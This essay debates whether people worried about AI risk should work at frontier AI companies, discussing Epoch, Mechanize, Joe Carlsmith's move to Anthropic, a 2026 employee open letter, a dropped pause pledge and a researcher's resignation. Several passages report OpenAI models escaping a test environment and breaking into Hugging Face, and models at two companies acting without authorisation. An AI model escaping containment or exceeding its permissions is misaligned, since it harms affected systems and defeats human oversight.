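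FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was one of Epoch's best-known products. OpenAI funded it, and its role became widely known in January 2025. This meant that OpenAI had paid for a test used to evaluate its own models. Even if it never misused that position, people would reasonably want to know about the funding before they read the results.

Some critics thought benchmarks of this kind were harmful even without a conflict of interest. Epoch looked for things that people did better than AI and built tests for them, which gave companies a clear target. Richard Ngo had made a broader version of this point in December 2024. He observed that people who worry about AI automating AI research publish tests for it and raise awareness inside the companies, which is much what they would do if they wanted to speed it up.

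But measurements also help people who want AI to slow down. Sevilla disagreed with *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very fast progress, but pointed out that both relied heavily on Epoch's work. Readers who took those forecasts as a reason for caution were partly relying on Epoch. Companies and their critics benefited from the same numbers, and it is hard to see how a refusal norm could have kept one benefit without the other.

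### Mechanize and the case for full automation

The founders of Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, favoured speed much more openly. The blogger thezvi reproduces their announcement in *You Better Mechanize*. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, and the founders wanted to automate all of that work as soon as possible because they expected abundance to follow. Their investors included Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Jeff Dean of Google. With backers like these, the founders could probably have raised the money even if everyone in the movement had refused to invest.

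Besiroglu's answer to people worried about their jobs was weaker than the general case for abundance. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports him saying that wages could rise because people would become more valuable in roles that AI can't perform. That is plausible while such roles remain, but a company that succeeds in automating everything will have removed them. He added that people also live on rents, dividends and government welfare. After full automation, nearly everyone would have to live on these, so a person with no property would depend on the generosity of whoever controlled the machines.

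One forum commenter thought this was dangerous as well as unfair. The commenter argued that people trade partly because they need each other's labour, and that if human labour becomes worthless, those with power have more reason to take what people own than to trade with them. This doesn't rule out abundance, but abundance for everyone would depend on political decisions that Mechanize wasn't going to make.

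The founders' case relied heavily on their views about timing. On a podcast that thezvi discusses, Besiroglu and Erdil said they didn't expect an AI that could do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. thezvi thought that if superintelligence is that far off, automating ordinary jobs mostly makes useful products, and hurrying could make sense. If superintelligence is near, the same work shortens the time left to prepare for it. Engadget reports that Anthropic claims in its stock market filing that AI better than top human experts could be widely available within a few years. A company about to sell shares has reasons to sound confident, but if Anthropic is even roughly right, the founders lose their best argument that their work is safe.

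### The charge of betrayal

Elmore replied to Besiroglu's announcement by calling him a traitor. Ngo made a similar complaint more carefully. He found it jarring that people known for testing AI systems, which he considered work for the public good, had used what they gained from it to speed up AI. Besiroglu replied that the founders had never belonged to the AI safety community. Ngo accepted that they were a less central example than he had thought, but still believed they had benefited enough from that community for his criticism to stand.

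Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, didn't feel betrayed. He wrote that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration, and that he had thought of them as allies for one purpose only. A forum user who had listened to hours of their podcasts came to the same conclusion. Barnett and Erdil had come close to mocking the traditional arguments about AI risk in a debate with each other, recorded before the company existed.

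Oliver Habryka disagreed, and quoted a statement from three months earlier in which Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, said that he took AI risks seriously. The statement may show that outsiders had reason to think Epoch's leadership cared about safety, but it is poor evidence of what Barnett, Besiroglu or Erdil had promised. The critics relied mostly on their impression of these three.

Others defended the company's aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worries about superintelligence, hoped for more specialised AI and saw Mechanize as a step towards it. Ngo answered that he had rarely heard a company pitch a less specialised product, since Mechanize wanted AI that could handle long tasks without clear criteria for success and coordinate with others. Ngo seems to have been right, because those skills are useful in almost any job.

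### What Epoch owed its donors

In February 2023, Epoch asked forum readers to fund its work until September 2025. Its director's views changed during that time. One commenter, careful not to accuse anyone, wondered whether an organisation in this position should offer to return unspent donations or pass them to another charity. A left-wing campaign group that moves to the centre shouldn't fund its new campaigns with money that left-wing donors gave for the old ones.

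The comparison only partly fits Epoch, because people give to a campaign group to support its position but to a research institute mainly to fund research, which Epoch kept producing. Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours should also repay people who gave before it decided to focus on AI. If organisations had to refund donors whenever they honestly changed their minds, they would have a strong reason not to do so, or not to admit it.

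Funders could instead make shorter grants and review the organisation's work before renewing them. That would limit how far an organisation could drift while spending old donations. But its staff would also worry constantly about the next grant and be more inclined to tell funders what they want to hear, which is a serious drawback for an institute whose job is to report facts that funders may not like.

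The three founders had a different relationship with the donors, because Epoch had paid them salaries for their work. One forum user claimed that they had basically used Open Philanthropy's money to develop a start-up idea. When someone asked for evidence, the user agreed that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly paid for Mechanize and said they had found no evidence that the founders had built it while at Epoch. The user still thought it likely that the founders' salaries had indirectly supported some of the early thinking.

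Even if that is true, it creates little debt. If an economist at a charity gets the idea for a business from her research, the charity's donors have no claim on the business unless she used the charity's property or broke her contract. Donors can fairly feel disappointed, and may fund someone else next time.

### Whether Mechanize made a difference

In April 2025, critics feared that Mechanize would hasten superintelligence, while others expected it to fail as most start-ups do. Its target market has since grown. Anthropic's revenue rose nearly fourteenfold in the year after Mechanize launched, and businesses have been paying far more for AI that does office work. This shows that demand for the founders' kind of product was real, but it is almost no evidence of how much they themselves contributed. The leading companies were already trying to make models better at long tasks, and could build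 simulated workplaces themselves or buy them from other suppliers.

To test either prediction, an outsider would need to know which models were trained on Mechanize's material and how much worse they would have been without it. A frontier company could measure the difference by training one version of a model with the material and one without. It would have little reason to publish the result, since its rivals could use it to decide what to buy.

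The founders later defended their project in an essay on technological determinism. One forum critic read it as a claim that everything is already decided, which would free the founders from moral responsibility. On that reading, the defence also undercuts their reason for starting the company, which was to bring abundance sooner. They can consistently say that automation is inevitable but its date isn't, in which case they are responsible for the date.

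### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what refusal would have led to in any of these cases. If Open Philanthropy had turned OpenAI down in 2017, OpenAI might have gone to commercial investors earlier, with nobody on its board to raise safety concerns. It might instead have spent a slower year or two looking for money.

The case for or against Anthropic depends heavily on what its founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, that company would have had more talent and one fewer rival. If they had left for universities, both companies' share of the field might have gone to less careful people, or some of the work might have happened later. Karnofsky's defence and his critics' objection each depend on an assumption about this, and we can't tell which assumption is right from Anthropic's actual sales figures or safety papers.

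The three cases are also an unusual sample. People argue about them because the organisations became prominent or the founders were outspoken. An engineer who turned down OpenAI in 2018 left no comparable record, and neither did a start-up that never found a first investor. Researchers could learn a little by tracing such refusals, for example by finding out how long a job stayed empty after a good candidate declined it and who eventually took it. But the effect of one engineer's refusal wouldn't show what would happen if several hundred refused together.

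## What people inside AI companies have been able to change

Many effective altruists at frontier AI companies think that those companies are dangerous and that they can do more good inside than by staying away. If they are right, a blanket norm of refusing such jobs would prevent a lot of good. There is little evidence of what engineers achieve by turning these jobs down, but people who accept them sometimes explain why, and later events give some evidence of what they achieved. The events of 2026 were a rough test of their view.

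### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the most candid defence of joining an AI company. Joe Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, eventually leading a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, known as its constitution or model spec.

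Carlsmith has some sympathy with the objection that a dangerous AI would ignore the document, since anyone can write "do not take over the world" and the hard part is building an AI that obeys. But he thinks an AI could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, just as King Midas starved because he got exactly what he asked for. The document may also affect how easily people can use a model to seize power. And he wanted to find out how ideas he had developed from a distance would work in practice.

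Carlsmith is much more pessimistic about the industry than one would expect of a new recruit. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future, and that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of relies on luck, or on AIs that nobody fully understands solving the problem quickly. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify the present risk, and that even someone who cared only about people alive today would probably do better to wait at least a few years. The only possible justification left for building superintelligence now is that somebody else would build it anyway.

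He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. A company at the frontier can study frightening behaviour in the newest models, set good examples for the industry and give governments credible evidence of danger, and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that a fair comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he distrusts arguments that rely on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices.

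Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on that verdict. An employee normally strengthens whatever her organisation is already doing, so working for a harmful one is usually harmful. But her own work can counteract the harm. A safety inspector at a reckless airline may save lives even if the world would be better off without the airline. This is a good argument against a norm of judging people by their employer, but a much weaker defence of someone whose job is to advance capabilities.

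Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he could say in public. He needs approval to write about his work there, but can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith was less strict about money. A commenter on his LessWrong post asked why someone who helps shape Claude would accept shares in the company, when a finding that further training was unsafe could cost him a fortune. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to take the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his family and his own freedom, and to reconsider later. He was honest about this, but his plan is weaker than a commitment made in advance, because the shares may be worth far more by the time he has a reason to give them up.

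He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and readers asked how anyone would recognise it. One of them quoted Karnofsky, who would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it only might want to, Karnofsky would first ask whether a pause would make the world take the danger seriously, or whether the world would dismiss the warning and carry on. So a company that followed his approach could keep going with a system it suspected was dangerous, because it expected its rivals to ignore the warning.

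One critic wrote that the post read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working towards an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith just weighed the objections differently. But the critic was right to compare working at Anthropic with the best job Carlsmith could find elsewhere. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about this comparison, but he didn't go into the details.

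### The case for always saying no

Several software engineers have asked another forum writer whether to work at a frontier AI company, and the writer always says no. The writer thinks these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on track to make it safe. Insisting on doing only safety work doesn't solve this, the writer argues, because most of that work either improves the next product, as RLHF did, or gives the company an excuse to keep going. The writer judges companies by whether they would notice that their safety efforts were failing and stop, and thinks every major company fails that test.

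Some people hope to blow the whistle from inside AI companies. One writer expects companies to keep their most important secrets from junior staff. A whistleblower also gets only one attempt, because the company will then move her away from anything sensitive. Evidence that terrifies an expert may leave a politician unmoved, so the whistleblower may wait for more obvious evidence until it is too late.

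Others hope to steer the company. To do that, a recruit would have to gain influence in an organisation already committed to speed, avoid being won over by it, push against its financial interests and then survive the backlash. The writer believes that safety-minded people already tried this at OpenAI and lost, and that engineers should instead go into policy or join one of the independent groups that test models and study how to control them.

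The "always no" advice is a little narrower than it sounds. In the comments, the writer explained that it was aimed at people who want AI to go well, and mainly at work that brings superintelligence closer. The writer thought it was fine to earn a living by making ordinary useful products.

The sharpest reply accused the writer of selective fatalism. If the companies have even a 20% chance of building superintelligence safely, someone who raised it to 20.01% would have done something extraordinary, because that would save about 820,000 of the 8.2 billion people now alive, in expectation.

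Another commenter asked what the improvement would cost. Suppose that non-profit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem if they had enough time. The commenter's figures make sense if success by either group is enough and the two chances are independent. The recruit's improvement then matters only in the 20% of cases where the non-profits fail, while any harm she does to the non-profits matters in the 80% of cases where the company fails. She does net harm if she speeds AI up enough to lower the non-profits' chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points:

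0.2 × 0.01 = 0.8 × 0.0025

If the non-profits' chance is only 10%, however, she can lower it by about 0.011 points, more than four times as much, before she does net harm. The person who wrote the original reply thought the whole case for staying away relied on controversial assumptions like this, which most people who worry about AI don't share. That seems right. Someone who does share these assumptions has good reason to follow the writer's advice, but the assumptions are a poor basis for a commitment meant to bind everyone in the movement.

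Another reader pointed out that even if outsiders solved the problem, someone inside an AI company would have to apply the solution. The writer answered that ordinary engineers could do so given a reliable manual. Perhaps they could, but nobody has such a manual, and people applying a half-finished method need to be able to tell when it has stopped working.

### Safety work, capabilities work and reputation

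Carlsmith and the writer who always says no are partly talking about different jobs. Carlsmith defends his own work on Claude's character and the work of alignment researchers he knows. His argument gives little support to the engineer offered a job making models better at long tasks, because her work would push in the same direction as the company. She would need some further plan, such as rising to a position where she could influence releases, and that plan would have to overcome all the obstacles to steering a company from inside. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction in its career advice.

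Carlsmith and the writer disagree about safety work that might also make models more capable. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too fastidious about this, though he sees arguments on both sides. The writer thinks a company will use such work to advance capabilities whenever it can.

A well-known recruit also lends the company credibility, whatever the job. If someone famous for worrying about AI joins Anthropic, people may conclude that Anthropic must be fairly safe. Carlsmith worried about this and published his reservations partly to show readers how limited his endorsement was. Effective altruists could adopt a norm of asking other prominent recruits to do the same. This would take little effort, but far more people will hear that Carlsmith joined than will read about his doubts.

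A warning about AI carries more weight when it comes from someone who builds AI. But one commenter noticed that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's fears, yet these fears didn't seem to guide the company's official lobbying, and urged the employees to ask the policy team why.

### A letter from 1,134 employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei, Carlsmith, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. An unofficial copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous.

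Anthropic's staff signed the open letter at a higher rate than staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

The letter did not ask any company to slow down, so people with very different views could sign it. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, one Anthropic employee thought the current pace was not yet dangerous, while an OpenAI employee feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. He has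 a point, but a blunter letter would probably have lost many of the senior signatories whose names got it noticed.

It is hard to say how much of this employees caused, because leaders at both companies were already discussing the idea before the summer's worst incident. In June, Anthropic had published research arguing that the world lacked the tools to slow AI down deliberately. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes a memo in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary.

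In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The letter appeared soon afterwards. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the breach seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. Notebookcheck reports that the list of signatories soon grew to 1,293 names.

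So the incident probably made the request more urgent. But while a campaign group can warn a senator that AI is moving too fast, only insiders could testify that the people who build it are afraid. If everyone worried about AI had refused to work at these companies, some of those names would have been missing, though the list doesn't show how many signatories had any connection with effective altruism.

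The letter put little pressure on the employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, which is much easier than slowing down, because it asks others to create the means for a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be needed, but no company is in a position to slow down alone.

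### A dropped pledge and a summer of pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Carlsmith had already written, about earlier changes to the same policy, that a company can revise its safety rules while following its own procedure for amending them. He argued that this limits how far anyone should rely on voluntary rules, especially as competition increases.

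The change is some of the best evidence against the idea that people can influence AI companies from inside. Anthropic probably has a larger share of worried employees than any other frontier company, and they either couldn't save the pledge or didn't want to. Some may have thought that a promise rivals would exploit was worse than no promise. That could be reasonable, but people would also be likely to come to believe it after years of competing with other companies.

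The pauses that summer seem to be stronger evidence that insiders can influence their companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. The incidents were the immediate cause, but Nolan also links the pauses to growing concern among researchers. A company whose staff all dismissed AI risk might have repaired its test environment and kept training.

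Still, worried employees did not prevent the breach at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected it first and contained it days before OpenAI connected the breach with its own tests. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

The government caused some of the clearest delays of 2026. Anthropic had to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Although the administration opposes most AI regulation, it held up releases within weeks, which employees with years of access had rarely been able to do.

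Whether the pauses offset insiders' contributions to AI progress depends on how much those insiders sped it up, which nobody knows. If insiders at OpenAI alone brought advanced AI forward by six months or more, as the defender of Open Philanthropy's grant guessed, a pause of a few weeks offsets only a small part of that. If insiders speed up progress only slightly, as Karnofsky thinks, a few weeks might be more than enough. Time gained late in AI development may also be more valuable than time lost earlier, as Bostrom argues, but only if researchers use the pause to study the new systems.

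### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon did capabilities work for three years, working on how to train AI models first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had signed the July letter, and on 8 September he resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his account, Anthropic's staff understand the danger well but believe no rival would be as careful, so they feel they have to get there first. Carlsmith gives nearly the same reason for thinking that Anthropic should not simply shut down alone.

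Two colleagues who stayed have publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thinks present models pose little risk but worries about future ones that improve themselves, according to NDTV. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees worried more. Coxon and these two colleagues knew roughly the same facts and made opposite choices, so the resignation is weak evidence that working inside achieves nothing.

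Coxon's departure drew wide attention because he had spent years inside AI companies. Forlini (2026) reports that his post had more than 150 million views within two days. Someone who had quietly refused OpenAI's offer three years earlier would not have had that audience. On the illustrative figures used for the engineer, three years of work by a person who is 90% replaceable bring powerful AI forward by about four minutes, so a post that delayed it by five minutes would more than offset that work. A researcher on model training at two leading companies probably brought it forward by much more than that, and nobody can measure the post's effect.

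Coxon asked researchers who remained to consider whether they should keep their heads down "or take this moment to call for different conditions". Several hundred employees could bargain with a company by threatening to leave together, because it would have to replace them all at once. People who refuse to work there give up this influence. But as far as the public record shows, nobody organised such a threat around the February pledge, so employees gained no influence this way.

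Amodei published his essay arguing for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation. The resignation may have affected when he published and how many people paid attention, but it probably didn't change what he believed, since he had signed the letter in July. Two days before the resignation, Pachocki had also said that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Politicians were also acting. Hajdari (2026), in *'A gamble with our lives'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. On the same day, New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) described the summer's incidents as a warning shot. Coxon himself said that the incidents had made agreements between American companies more viable.

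The essay is strong evidence that someone worried about AI can reach the top of a frontier company and still publicly call for a slowdown, but much weaker evidence that he can bring one about. Amodei has more power over Anthropic than any engineer could have, yet the company still trains frontier models, as its rivals do. President Trump quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown.

### The Trump administration's attacks

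Officials also attacked effective altruism by name. Forlini quotes a Department of War post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of using sanctimonious rhetoric to strong-arm the military. According to Khaleej Times, a White House memo said the movement preferred saving "shrimp over families". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said organisations tied to the movement were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

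Effective altruism drew all this blame even though it had no refusal norm and many of its members worked inside the companies, so leaving the question to individual judgement clearly hasn't protected it. The officials mostly object to warnings about AI and to the regulation that might follow, and effective altruists would keep supporting both whatever they decided about working at AI companies. By adopting a formal norm, the movement would therefore lose less of this administration's goodwill than it would have if nobody in Washington had heard of it.

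A written rule against helping AI companies advance could still do harm. Sacks accuses a network of organisations of working together behind the scenes, and at present effective altruists can truthfully answer that they disagree with one another. The rule would give him a document to cite as evidence. Officials might also press companies and government agencies to distrust anyone connected with the movement, which would hurt the safety researchers and policy staff whom a narrow norm was meant to leave alone. No one has been reported purged in this way, but it would be a serious loss.

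On the other side, a norm would answer the complaint that effective altruists warn people about a technology while helping to build it. That complaint matters most to the many people who haven't made up their minds, and the attacks don't seem to have reassured them about AI. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and she reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. People who are afraid of AI don't necessarily trust effective altruists, though, and some people fear that the attacks will make AI safety a partisan issue just as politicians from different camps are starting to agree on rules.

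Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism sees the scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He pointed to attendance at the October conference in New York as a sign of recovery after FTX's collapse. If people are curious, as he says, newcomers will ask why some effective altruists work at Anthropic while others think nobody should. Carlsmith's post offers one answer, which they can check against what Anthropic does next.
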